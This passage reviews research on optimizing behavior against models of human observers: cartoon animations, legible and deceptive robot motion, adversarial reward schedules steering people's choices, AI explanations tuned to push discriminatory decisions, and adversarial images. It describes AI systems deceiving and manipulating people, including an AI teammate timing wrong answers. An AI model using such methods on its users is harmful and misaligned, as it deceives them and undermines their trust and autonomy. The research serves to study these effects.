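The "plot twist" objective is designed to create a false belief. It sums P(ρ > 0) over the first half of the animation and P(ρ < 0) over the second half. The search found an animation in which the robot pushes the cheese to the pink tile, apparently to help, and then keeps pushing until it traps the cheese against a wall. In a reversed version, the robot approaches the cheese on the pink tile as if to push it off. The cheese walks on toward green, which turns out to be its goal, and the robot pushes it there.

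Another objective produces dramatic irony, in which a robot means to help the cheese but has misunderstood what it wants. The observer model has no hypothesis in which the robot is mistaken, so Chandra and colleagues instead required that the cheese appear to want green, and that the robot's behavior look hostile if the cheese wants green but helpful if it wants pink. They relied on real viewers to conclude that the robot is confused.

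The kitchen search used beam search, which builds an animation one step at a time and keeps only the best few partial versions. It did not use gradients because moves such as north and east are discrete. For most examples, trying 500 random starting positions and keeping one version from each was enough. Each animation took less than two minutes on a server with 44 processors.

### What real viewers concluded

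Chandra and colleagues used their method to generate 20 animations each of helping, hindering and indifference, and used ordinary planning to generate the same number. Ninety-eight people online each watched a random subset, without knowing that a computer had made the animations. They reported whether the robot was helping, hindering or indifferent, or whether it was unclear.

For helping, an average of 73% of viewers gave the intended answer when the animation came from the optimizer, and 6% when it came from ordinary planning. For hindering, the figures were 62% and 29%. The two methods conveyed indifference about equally well (73% and 75%), since characters that follow ordinary plans often don't interact.

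This is better evidence of transfer than the face study. The viewers had no part in designing the search, and the animations came from random seeds 0 to 19, which leaves little room for picking the best ones. But the comparison favors the optimizer, which could choose among 500 starting positions and decide when the cheese's moves succeeded, while the ordinary planner had to work from a random start. Some of the improvement may therefore come from these advantages, which an AI system acting around people usually lacks, rather than from more expressive behavior. The study also left out the plot twists, so it doesn't show whether viewers held the false belief before the twist.

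A second experiment did test a false belief. In a physics simulator, a hopping figure built like a desk lamp pulls a box up a hill. Chandra and colleagues trained one controller to pull a light box and another to pull a box five times as heavy. The modeled viewer compares each frame with simulations of both and infers which box the figure is pulling. Gradient descent then adjusted small additions to the light-box controller's actions to make the viewer as confident as possible that the light box was heavy. The figure ended up moving as if it were struggling with its load.

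Thirty-five people watched pairs of animations and judged which box was heavier. They picked a truly heavy box over a light one 97% of the time. They picked the mime's light box over an equally light one 95.7% of the time, and over the truly heavy box 68.6% of the time.

The observer model could not have predicted that last result because it allows for only two weights. At most, it can assign full probability to the mime's box being the heavy one. People can imagine an even heavier box, and the movements that best separated heavy from light apparently led them to do so.

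### Repairs to the observer model

Ullman and colleagues tested their observer model only on hand-designed stories about sensible characters. An optimizer can propose any sequence of moves, including many that no sensible character would make. Chandra and colleagues had to add several things to the model and the objective before the search gave good results.

Chandra and colleagues began with irrational behavior. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the available hypotheses, even if none fits well. Suppose an odd move has a probability of 0.001 if the robot is helping and 0.00001 if it is hindering. A viewer who considers only these two hypotheses, and starts by thinking them equally likely, becomes 99% sure that the robot is helping, even though a helpful robot almost never makes that move. A person would be more likely to think the robot was broken. The researchers therefore added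 hypotheses in which a character picks its moves at random. With five actions available, a random mover makes the odd move with probability 0.2. If that hypothesis starts out as likely as each of the others, its probability rises to 99.5% after the move.

The new hypotheses are not enough, because the animator's objective still computes the probability of helping assuming both characters are rational, and under that assumption the odd move is still evidence of helping. So the total score includes another term, the probability that both characters are rational, summed over every step. This term lowers the score of an animation full of odd moves, though such an animation can still score highest if it gains enough from the other terms.

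The search also chose whether each of the cheese's moves succeeded. Ten failures in a row have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, but that improbability doesn't affect the modeled viewer's inferences, because a move is equally likely to fail whatever the characters want. A real audience would dismiss the animation as contrived, or conclude that the cheese succeeds less than 60% of the time. Chandra and colleagues added a penalty of (p − 0.6)², where p is the share of moves that succeed. This keeps the overall rate plausible but doesn't account for when the failures happen. Nine successes followed by six failures would incur no penalty, even if every failure came when it suited the story.

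Another problem was that the search could establish a belief early and be rewarded for it at every later step, because the characters' goals never change in the original model. The repaired model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance after each turn that everything hidden from the viewer, including goals, changes at random. Chandra and colleagues describe this as slow forgetting, which forces the search to keep supplying evidence. But at that rate, a confident viewer who sees nothing new loses almost no confidence over a 15-step animation. The change probably matters more because it limits how certain the viewer can become, so a few strange moves can outweigh a long record of sensible ones.

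One storytelling objective was for the viewer to see the robot's fortunes rise, fall and rise again. Her judgment of how well the robot is doing depends on what she thinks its goal is, so the search could raise its apparent fortunes by changing her mind about that goal. This required a further fix, an extra term that penalizes shifts in her beliefs about the characters' goals from one step to the next.

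The designers found these gaps by thinking about how real audiences would interpret strange animations. They report no study without the repairs, so it is unclear how many artifacts the original model would have produced. The repaired model was still imperfect. In the published helping example, the modeled viewer was confident from the beginning that the robot was helping, but on average 27% of real viewers did not report helping in animations of this type. Some of them may not have been paying attention.

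### Legible motion and the missing third answer

Robotics researchers had encountered and measured the problem of irrational-looking behavior ten years earlier. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets someone who doesn't know the goal quickly work it out. The two can conflict. When two bottles stand close together, reaching straight for the right-hand one is predictable, but swinging out to the right makes the choice clear sooner.

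Also in 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, used gradient ascent to make movements more legible. Their modeled observer expects efficient motion. For each goal G, she compares the cost of getting there through the robot's current position Q with the cost of going directly from the start S:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G(q) is the lowest cost of getting from q to G. C is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The probabilities therefore depend only on how well the path suits each goal compared with the others, however roundabout it has been.

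A simplified example shows how this affects an optimizer. Two goals sit at −1 and 1 on a line, the robot starts halfway between them, and V is half the squared distance to the goal. If the goals are equally likely at first, the odds in favor of the right-hand one are exp(2x), where x is the robot's position. The probability of that goal is 88% when the robot reaches it at x = 1, 98% when the robot has overshot it by one unit at x = 2, and 99.8% at x = 3.

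Dragan and Srinivasa proved that in some scenes the optimized motion can become "arbitrarily unpredictable" in this way. They therefore put a limit on C and tested with people how large it should be. In their main experiment, 297 people each watched one of seven versions of a slow video in which a dot headed for one of two goals, and stopped it as soon as they felt confident which goal it was. Participants' scores, which combined correctness and speed, rose as the limit increased to 40 and then stopped rising, although raising the limit never lowers the legibility score the search can reach.

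The researchers expected people to do worse at the highest limit, 320, but on this measure they did not. People who saw that version tended either to guess immediately or to wait until the end, so the measure could not reveal confusion in the middle. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of the movement and then had to answer. They were more confident and more accurate at a limit of 40 than at 320 or with no exaggeration. People in the 320 group also believed much more strongly that the robot was heading for neither goal (t(57) = 5.7, p < 0.001).

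The observer model has no hypothesis that the robot is pursuing neither goal, just as the original kitchen model had no random movers. Chandra and colleagues added the missing hypothesis. Dragan and Srinivasa instead kept the search inside the range where the model worked, and noted that this does not fix the model. Their experiments found the limit of that range for one simple scene, but the limit could be quite different for another scene or robot.

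### Motion designed to deceive

Designers can use an observer model to hide a robot's goal as well as to make it clear. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, used almost the same model but reversed the gradient to minimize the probability it assigned to the robot's actual goal over the course of the movement. With two possible goals, the best solution is to exaggerate the movement toward the wrong one and turn back late. Six novices who designed deceptive paths by hand used this strategy in 67% of cases.

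Dragan and colleagues compared the model's path with a novice's, a professional animator's and a straight line. Each of 234 people saw part of one path and guessed the goal. All three deceptive paths misled people significantly more than the straight line did, and the model's path did nearly as well as the animator's. The model's path was least deceptive near the end, where 65% of people guessed correctly. The novice's path, which hovered around the wrong goal before moving on, worked better there. The gradient search favored smooth paths and did not find this strategy.

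A further study with 313 people compared three strategies that the model could generate. As predicted, exaggerating toward the wrong goal deceived people most. A deliberately ambiguous path, straight up the middle, deceived people more than the model predicted. It should have left them evenly divided and unsure, but a surprising number were very confident that the robot was "clearly" moving toward one goal or the other. This is at least partly a gap in the model, since nothing in it implies that an ambiguous path would make people so confident.

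The method also worked on a real robot arm with seven joints. In a study with 120 people, the deceptive reach misled them far more than the direct one (F(1,117) = 150.81, p < 0.0001). Some explained away the arm's final turn toward the other bottle, suggesting it was just getting its hand into the right position.

Better search can make such deception more effective. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) used linear programming, which finds the best path overall, whereas gradient descent can stop at a path that is only better than similar ones. In a scene with obstacles, its paths deceived people significantly more than those from Dragan and colleagues' gradient descent (p < 0.001). An older method based on rules of thumb also beat gradient descent, which was therefore the weakest of the three at finding misleading paths in this setting.

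None of these observer models allows for the robot trying to mislead. That seems roughly accurate for a first meeting. When Dragan and colleagues had 51 people face the robot six times, the exaggerated path fooled everyone in the first round. By the sixth round it did significantly worse than the ambiguous path (F(1,39) = 7.74, p < 0.01), because people could work out that the robot always signaled the wrong goal. Drivers had similarly learned to get around the influencing car.

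The robot could counter this too. In a two-goal game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best long-run strategy is to signal the true or the false goal at random, with equal probability. Exaggerating in the first round and then mixing signals this way deceived people more over all six rounds than either of the other strategies did. The robot's honest moves kept people trusting its signals.

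In a separate game with 12 people, trust in the robot fell after a single deceptive reach, but five of them did not believe the robot had deceived them on purpose. Three of the five thought its arm had to move that way. The sample is tiny, but if this is common, people will often fail to correct for deception because they don't notice it.

### Writing observer models in memo

The kitchen and robot studies each needed a custom program. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more general tool, a programming language called memo. Its vocabulary includes "chooses", "thinks" and "observes", and programmers can nest these to describe one person's beliefs about another's beliefs.

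*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its language with two people, Ali and Zoe. Ali chooses a bar for its quality and its distance from work. Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know where he will go, so she imagines his choice and then makes her own. Suppose there are two bars, and she thinks he has a 70% chance of choosing the first. If meeting him is worth 10 points, the first bar has an expected value of 7 to her and the second 3. A softmax-rational Zoe with β = 1 goes to the first bar 98% of the time, and if she is right about Ali's odds, they meet 69% of the time.

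A programmer using a general-purpose probabilistic language can easily get this wrong by giving extra weight to every outcome in which the two meet. With these numbers, the program would put their chance of meeting at 99.995%, as if Zoe could read Ali's mind. In memo, the programmer has to state who is thinking and who is choosing, and the language will not run a program that gives someone knowledge they could not have.

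That check catches incoherent models but not inaccurate ones, so a memo program with the wrong β, or with no "neither goal" hypothesis, will run normally. The language makes it easier to build the kind of observer model that Chandra and colleagues used in the kitchen example, but a programmer would still have to think of the repairs.

memo works by enumeration. It computes with every combination of possibilities at once, by compiling the model into array programs for JAX, Google's library for fast numerical computing. Some models run 3,000 times faster or more as a result. The possibilities must be finite, although a fine grid can stand in for a continuous quantity. Enumeration also avoids the random sampling errors that a search through the earlier vision models could have exploited.

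The memo documentation describes the code that JAX produces as differentiable, and MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* describes the inference as "end-to-end differentiable". Both describe using gradients to fit models to data, by adjusting parameters such as β until the predictions match what people do. The abstract of the 2025 paper does not mention gradients and attributes memo's speed to array programming.

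The same machinery can differentiate the model's predictions with respect to what a person sees. If Ali has a 70% chance of choosing the first bar, a small increase in its apparent quality raises that chance at a rate of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21 per unit. A psychologist would adjust the model until it matched Ali's choices, but an advertiser could keep the model fixed and adjust the bar's apparent quality until Ali came in. All-or-nothing inputs, such as kitchen moves, have no such slope, but a fast program can try many of them.

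## Choices steered through models of human learning

Psychologists have run searches much like the advertiser's and recorded what real people then chose. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the Choice Engineering Competition, in which researchers tried to steer people toward one of two options that paid equally well. The organizers wanted to know whether explicit models of human learning would steer choices better than psychological intuition.

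### One hundred choices, fifty rewards

Each player chose between two options 100 times and learned after each choice whether it had earned her a cent. The entrants decided which choices would pay, but they had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option. Their score was the percentage of choices that went to the target, an option picked in advance. A player who always chose the same option would earn 25 cents, whichever option it was, and a player who chose at random would earn 25 cents on average.

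Players never saw whether the option they passed over carried a reward. An entrant could therefore assign a reward to the non-target option when the player was unlikely to choose it. The reward counted toward the required 25, but she would probably never see it. To do this, the entrant had to predict her next choice well.

In the static track, entrants fixed the whole schedule beforehand, choosing from about 6 × 10^46 that the rules allowed. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that set each reward after seeing the player's earlier choices. The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people online. Each person faced one entry, and the organizers assigned more people to the entries that were doing best.

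### Two models of the player

Q-learning is the most familiar model of this kind of learning. It keeps one number Q for each option, an estimate of what that option pays. When the player chooses option k and receives r (1 for a reward, 0 for none), the model updates the estimate for that option only:

Q_k,new = Q_k + α(r − Q_k)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each outcome moves the estimate. Choices then follow the softmax rule, with Q as the value.

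Suppose α = 0.3, β = 3, and both estimates start at 0. If the player's first choice of the target is rewarded, its estimate rises to 0.3 and the chance that she chooses it again is 71%. A second reward raises these to 0.51 and 82%, and one unrewarded choice then lowers them only to 0.36 and 75%. The other option's estimate stays at 0 as long as she doesn't choose it. A few early rewards can therefore keep her choosing the target for a while, and during that time she has only about a one-in-four chance of receiving a reward placed on the other option.

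The main rival model was CATIE, by the psychologists Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev. The name stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration, the four tendencies it combines. Trend means favoring an option whose payoffs have been improving, inertia means repeating the last choice, and exploration means trying an option to see what happens. The contingent average differs most from Q-learning. It averages an option's payoffs only from earlier occasions that followed a similar run of events.

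In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, reward schedules steered a simulated Q-learner less effectively when they were optimized for the wrong model. The static schedule optimized for Q-learning drew 64% of choices to the target, while the one optimized for CATIE drew 53%. A simple schedule that put all the target's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last drew 55%. Among schedules that adapted to the player, the one optimized for Q-learning reached 70% and the one optimized for CATIE reached 52%.

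That order reversed with real players in the static track. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein published the results in 2025, and the Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that a CATIE-based schedule did best, significantly ahead of those based on Q-learning. The same kind of schedule had barely influenced a simulated Q-learner. This supports CATIE as a model of humans, but it isn't a clean comparison of the two models because the competition tested schedules, which can do badly if their designers search poorly or choose the wrong parameters.

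### An entry built on patterns

The most effective entry came from the dynamic track and used no fitted model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* and call it RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". The idea came from watching colleagues try out early schedules. The colleagues kept saying they had figured out the logic, according to *Behind RaCaS*, Shani-Narkiss's account of the project.

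RaCaS rewarded the target option in a pattern that players could try to work out. At first every second choice of the target was rewarded, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, before the intervals shortened again toward the end. If a player tried the other option, the pattern paused until she had committed to the target again. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the program switched to an easier pattern. The program placed the other option's rewards on trials when the target was also due a reward, and left any remaining ones for the final trials.

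The two versions of RaCaS drew 70.4% and 69.2% of choices to the target, or 69.8% together. They led the best static schedule by between 2 and 8 points (95% confidence intervals), so that schedule must have drawn about 65%. The same team had also entered static schedules based on intuition, which grouped the target's rewards early and hid the other option's rewards on the guess that people rarely switch just after a win. The best of these drew about 64%, not significantly different from the static winner. The Hebrew University states that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those informed by intuition alone, which is probably true of the intuitive static entries as a group but not of the best one.

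Following the pattern reduced players' earnings. Those facing RaCaS averaged about 25 cents, no better than chance, while players facing the other entries typically earned more. Within the RaCaS group, people who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 28 cents, and the rest averaged 24.6 cents.

A Q-learner would respond to the pattern differently. Suppose that every third choice of the target gives a reward and α is again 0.3. Once the estimate settles into a cycle, it is 0.46 just after a reward and falls to 0.22 after two misses, when the next reward is due. With β = 3 and the other option's estimate at 0, the simulated player's chance of switching rises from 20% to 34% over the same period. Someone who has spotted the pattern has the most reason to stay after the second miss, and RaCaS used that moment to hide rewards on the other option. A designer searching with a Q-learning model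 would avoid hiding them then. This looks like a missed blind spot, an input that misleads people but not the model. A contingent average might do better, since it can register that a reward usually follows two misses.

The experiment doesn't establish that regularity itself attracted people. RaCaS also led players to find more of the target's rewards than the other option's, so the target seemed more rewarding, and an ordinary reward learner would also have come to prefer it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that standard reward-learning models can't account for all of their results, but they leave open whether people liked the predictability, the sense of control or the reduced risk. A version with the same number of rewards at irregular intervals would help separate these explanations.

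Fitting Q-learning to people's choices can also suggest weaknesses that they don't have. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted it to choices simulated from an unbiased Bayesian learner. The fitted parameters showed biases commonly reported in people, such as learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones. A Bayesian learner who starts out with no idea how often an option gives a reward moves her estimate a third of the way toward the first outcome, but only a thirteenth of the way toward the eleventh. A model with a constant learning rate α cannot reproduce that slowing, and the fit compensates with apparent biases. A schedule designed to exploit those biases could therefore be targeting an artifact of the model.

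### A network fitted to people's choices

Entrants in the competition had to decide for themselves which human tendencies mattered. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a neural network to find them. Using data that Dan and Loewenstein had published on the choices of 484 people, they trained a small recurrent network to predict each next choice. The network carried an internal state from one step to the next, and each choice and its outcome changed that state, so the network could learn habits that nobody had named.

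A second network, the adversary, was then trained by reinforcement learning to get the first network, the simulated player, to choose the target option. On every trial, the adversary received the player's internal state and decided whether each option would give a reward, under the competition's limit of 25 rewards per option. The method needed far more simulated games than the researchers could have run with people, but it didn't need gradients through the human model.

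In the test, 157 people played against the finished adversary while the first network tracked their choices. They chose the target 70% of the time, significantly more than half (p < 0.001). The simulated player had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so the adversary shifted people's choices away from an even split by about three-quarters as much as predicted. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that part of the shortfall may come from differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who took the test.

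That result almost equals RaCaS's 69.8% in the same task, though with different participants. One method needed data from hundreds of players and a long automated search, while the other needed a good guess about what people like.

In simulated games, the adversary rewarded the target generously at first and then more sparingly, which saved rewards for later while keeping the player on the target. Once the player had settled there, it assigned the other option's rewards to turns when the player wouldn't choose that option. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other option and getting no reward. Against them, the adversary waited for such a try and then placed a reward on the option they had just left.

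Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a network that had learned from 1,000 simulated Q-learners. The supplement to Dezfouli and colleagues' paper swaps the two adversaries, and the results show how much depends on the human model. Each figure is the percentage of choices that went to the target:

| Adversary trained against | Tested on the Q-learning network | Tested on the human-trained network | Tested on people |
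|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Q-learners' choices | 73.8% | 58.1% | not tested |
| Real people's choices | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

Changing the model that the adversary trained on made an 18-point difference against the human-trained network. The adversary's tactics explain some of that difference. Against Q-learners, it assigned a few rewards to the target option in the first half and none to the other option until later, and this training did not require it to handle players who alternate.

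The comparison exaggerates the human-trained adversary's advantage because that adversary is playing against the network it trained on. No people played against the Q-learning adversary, but if it reached 58% with them too, the gap there would be about 12 points instead of 18. The Q-learning parameters also came from Dan and Loewenstein, and no refitting to the 484 players is reported, so a better-tuned Q-learning model might have come closer. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), an AI teammate timed its wrong trivia answers using a model of the team's trust, and it likewise did more damage with a neural network than with an explicit cognitive model.

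### Errors and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on two other tasks. In the first, people had to press a key for a common "go" symbol but not for a rare "no-go" symbol. The adversary controlled only the order of the 350 symbols, 90% of which had to be "go", and it couldn't react to the player. The human model was fitted to data from 770 people who had seen random orders. It predicted that mistakes on "no-go" symbols would become more common over time, so the adversary moved these symbols toward the end. It still kept them somewhat spread out, since a cluster would have made people more cautious.

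The 139 people in the test made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random (p < 0.001). Both averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors, which removed careless players but would also have removed anyone the adversary had caused to make that many.

The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the player received 20 units and could send any number of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the adversary chose how much to give back. The human model was based on data from 232 people who had played against random repayments. These people had generally invested more after a generous repayment.

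One adversary learned to earn as much as possible. It repaid well at first, returning up to 75% to coax a cautious investor, then cut its repayments sharply and gave nothing back in the last round. With 209 real investors, it earned significantly more than a random player did. A second adversary aimed to equalize both sides' earnings. If someone invested 10 units, it could return about 10 of the resulting 30, leaving each side with 20. With 155 people, the gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with the random player or the first adversary. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

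These human models had at most ten units, and each learned a single task. Centaur, published in 2025, is far more general. It is a large language model that its developers fine-tuned on millions of choices from 160 psychology experiments. None of the schedules or adversaries described above were found by searching against a model of this kind. The competition's task would be a convenient test, since methods that don't use such a model can already reach about 70% on it.

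### What the adversary changes in a player

*Attractor Inversion* (2026) later examined how such an adversary changes the way people respond to outcomes. George, Iyer and colleagues fitted even smaller recurrent networks, with four units, to behavioral data from the two-option and go/no-go tasks. They apparently reanalyzed existing data, because their two published abstracts mention no new participants, and the tasks and the type of network that theirs replaces match those of Dezfouli and colleagues.

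The method computes where a fitted network would settle if the same event kept repeating. For repeated unrewarded choices of one option, this resting point moved from −0.24 under ordinary rewards to +1.11 under the adversary. If these are log-odds of choosing that option again, the chance rises from 44% to 75%. The response to rewarded choices did not change significantly. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary works by changing how people react to unrewarded choices, which fits the fact that it rewards the target only occasionally.

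They also report that a person's baseline resting point predicts her susceptibility (r = −0.60), and propose screening people on this basis. That claim needs a test on new people. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, some negative correlation would appear by chance alone, because anyone whose baseline measurement happens to be too low will seem to rise more. The reported slope of −0.86 is close to the −1 that would result if the later measurement were unrelated to the baseline.

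### Explanations tuned to a model of the reader

Reward schedules influence people over many trials. An AI adviser can also try to influence a single decision by choosing which reasons to show. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, did this using the gradients of a model of human behavior.

The participants made yes-or-no judgments with the help of an AI recommendation. In one task, they read a short profile and decided whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the other three, they judged whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was politically biased, and whether a text was toxic. Each recommendation came with an explanation, which listed scores for how much each feature had supposedly counted. For example, the explanation for a profile might show a positive score for education and a negative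 one for working hours. LIME and SHAP, two standard methods, produce such scores by analyzing the AI system.

Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people and trained a small neural network for each task. From the case, the recommendation and the explanation, it predicted what a person would decide, and it was right 65% to 79% of the time. Then they searched for explanations that would produce a chosen decision. Starting from random scores e, each step moved them by

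e_new = e − η ∇_e [L_behavior + λ L_consistency]

L_behavior is small when the human model predicts the chosen decision. L_consistency is 0 if the scores add up in favor of the AI's actual recommendation and 1 otherwise. A penalty that jumps from 0 to 1 gives the search no slope to follow, so it may constrain the search less than intended. The search did not use the AI system whose reasoning the scores supposedly explained.

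In the harmful version, the explanations pushed people toward discriminatory decisions, such as judging that men had high incomes and women low ones, or that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In the text tasks, the target decision depended on a text's political leaning or on the race of its victims. The researchers gave 310 new people these explanations and 603 others the standard ones, all with the same AI recommendations.

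Li and Yin measured unfairness by the difference between groups in false positives and in false negatives. The manipulated explanations significantly increased the false-positive difference in the income and reoffending tasks (p < 0.05) and the false-negative difference in the political-bias task (p < 0.01). The effect in the toxicity task was only marginal (p < 0.1). So the effect transferred to new people, but Li and Yin did not report a significant increase on both measures in any task. The human model was least accurate in the political-bias task, at 65%, but that task still produced one of the clearest effects.

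The same search could also help people. Li and Yin estimated the right answer by combining a person's independent judgment with the AI's recommendation, then tuned the explanations toward that answer. Decisions became significantly more accurate in every task except toxicity, where people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. These 276 participants were recruited in a later round, so the comparison is somewhat weaker than a randomized one.

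Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong, but they base this on ratings and don't report how many noticed. Participants rated the explanations for transparency, usefulness, comprehensibility and agreement with their own reasoning, and also rated their satisfaction and their trust in the AI. The ratings did not differ significantly between manipulated and standard explanations. However, someone could have found a score odd and still given an average rating. Each participant also saw only one kind of explanation, so nobody could compare a manipulated explanation with a genuine one.

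## What decides whether an optimized input fools the person or only the model

Optimized inputs have varied widely in how well they work on people. The reward schedules designed by a neural-network adversary moved people's choices about three-quarters as far as predicted, but only about one in ten optimized faces worked. Any search against an imperfect model should find inputs that affect people somewhat less than the model predicts, and a short calculation shows how large that shortfall can get.

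### How a search selects the model's errors

Let H(x) be a person's response to an input x, such as how strongly she approves of it, and let M(x) be the model's prediction of that response. The difference between them is the model's error e(x), so

M(x) = H(x) + e(x)

A search for the highest M favors inputs to which the person responds strongly, but it also favors inputs on which the model's prediction is too high.

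Suppose that H and e vary independently from one candidate input to the next, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. Their standard deviations are σ_H and σ_e. The variance of M is then σ_H² + σ_e², and its covariance with H is σ_H². Now take the quantity H − kM and choose k so that this quantity has no correlation with M:

σ_H² − k(σ_H² + σ_e²) = 0

For normal variables like these, no correlation means independence. Learning that M = m therefore leaves the average of H − kM at zero, so the average of H must be km:

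E[H | M = m] = m · σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_e²)

The San Francisco observer made the same correction when she discounted her thermometer's reading. Here the model corresponds to the thermometer and the person's response to the temperature.

The best of 1,000 random draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. With σ_H = 1 and σ_e = 0.5, the standard deviation of M is √1.25, or about 1.12, so the winning candidate scores about 3.6. The person's average response is that score divided by 1.25, or about 2.9. With σ_e = 2, the winner scores about 7.2, but the person's response averages a fifth of that.

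| σ_e | Candidates searched | Winner's score | Person's average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

The worst model in the table produces the highest scores. A longer search against it increases the person's response slightly, but the gap between score and response grows from 5.8 to 8.7.

Even this model does better than choosing at random, which would give an average response of 0, but this advantage depends on the errors following a bell curve. If a bug adds 20 points to just one of the 1,000 candidates, the search will pick that candidate almost every time, and the average response to it will be 0.

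### Small errors with steep slopes

Picking the best of 1,000 ready-made candidates is a mild form of search. Gradient descent follows the model's slopes, and these can be badly wrong even if its predictions are accurate. Suppose the person's response is simply H(x) = x, and the model's error is

e(x) = 0.01 · sin(1000x)

The error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is 10 · cos(1000x). The true slope is 1 everywhere, so the model's slope ranges from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign at about 47% of points. Somebody who checked the model's predictions to the nearest tenth would find nothing wrong.

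With a single input this does little harm, because the search climbs to the top of the nearest ripple and gains at most 0.02 of false score. But a color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number adds its own small ripple to the model's error, and the ripples largely cancel on most images, leaving a typical total error of about 0.01. An optimizer can move every number to the peak of its ripple at once, which multiplies the typical error by √(2 × 150,528), or about 549, to 5.5. This requires changing each number by at most 0.0032 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so nobody would see the difference.

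The number of inputs the optimizer can adjust matters a great deal. The eraser search adjusted roughly eight numbers, and with eight ripples an optimizer could raise the error only fourfold, to 0.04.

Real networks have more complicated errors than this, but they react strongly to tiny changes. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the networks' internal representations of images are fragmented, whereas primates' are smooth.

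### Adversarial images shown to people

Image classifiers are the best-studied example. In a well-known case, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change people can't see. Chandra and colleagues relied on evidence that such images don't fool people, but that evidence is now more mixed.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed images to fool people as well as models. They optimized each image against ten networks at once, and gave the networks an extra layer that blurs the picture away from the center of gaze, as the eye does. Pixels could change by up to 32 of the 256 brightness levels, which is visible, but people with unlimited time can generally still recognize the object.

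Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of noise patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". Control images carried the same kind of perturbation upside down. People made more mistakes on the optimized images than on the controls (p < 0.001 for pets and for vegetables, p = 0.05 for spiders and snakes). When a picture of something else, such as an airplane, carried a perturbation that pushed the networks toward "dog", people chose "dog" more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

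Ten networks might work better than one because averaging them can reduce σ_e in the formula for E[H | M = m]. If their errors were independent, averaging would divide σ_e by √10. An error of 2 would fall to 0.63, and the average response to the best of 1,000 candidates would rise from 1.4 to 2.7. Real networks share many errors, so the gain must be smaller. Elsayed and colleagues' images also fooled two networks outside the original ten, between 57% and 89% of the time.

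Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested people on images that other researchers had made purely to fool machines. Some were abstract patterns that a network had labeled as a bagel or a pinwheel. Across eight experiments, 1,800 people mostly had to guess which label the machine had given. When they chose between the machine's label and a random one, they were right 74% of the time, where chance was 50%.

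This doesn't mean the images fooled anyone. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can resemble a dog without appearing to be one, and they doubt that people could have identified most of the objects without seeing the labels.

Even the resemblance was fairly weak. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data and found that people with 48 labels to choose from agreed with the network on about 10% of images, compared with 2% by chance. They then ran an experiment in which the alternative labels also suited the image. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network had labeled a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was 28.5%, barely above the chance level of 25%. With random alternatives it was 49.8%.

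Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, and gave people as long as they liked. In one experiment, about 390 people saw pairs of copies of the same photograph. For example, one copy might be perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and people were asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of 2 levels, they chose the copy perturbed toward the named class 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that had played no part in making the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is therefore real but tiny. People also made few mistakes when asked to name the object in one of these images.

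The same team repeated the earlier cat-and-dog task without a time limit. People misclassified 13.5% of the optimized images and 8.9% of the controls, so the effect may not depend on brief exposure. However, the larger perturbations in this task may have misled some people just by covering useful parts of the picture.

### Differences that the model ignores

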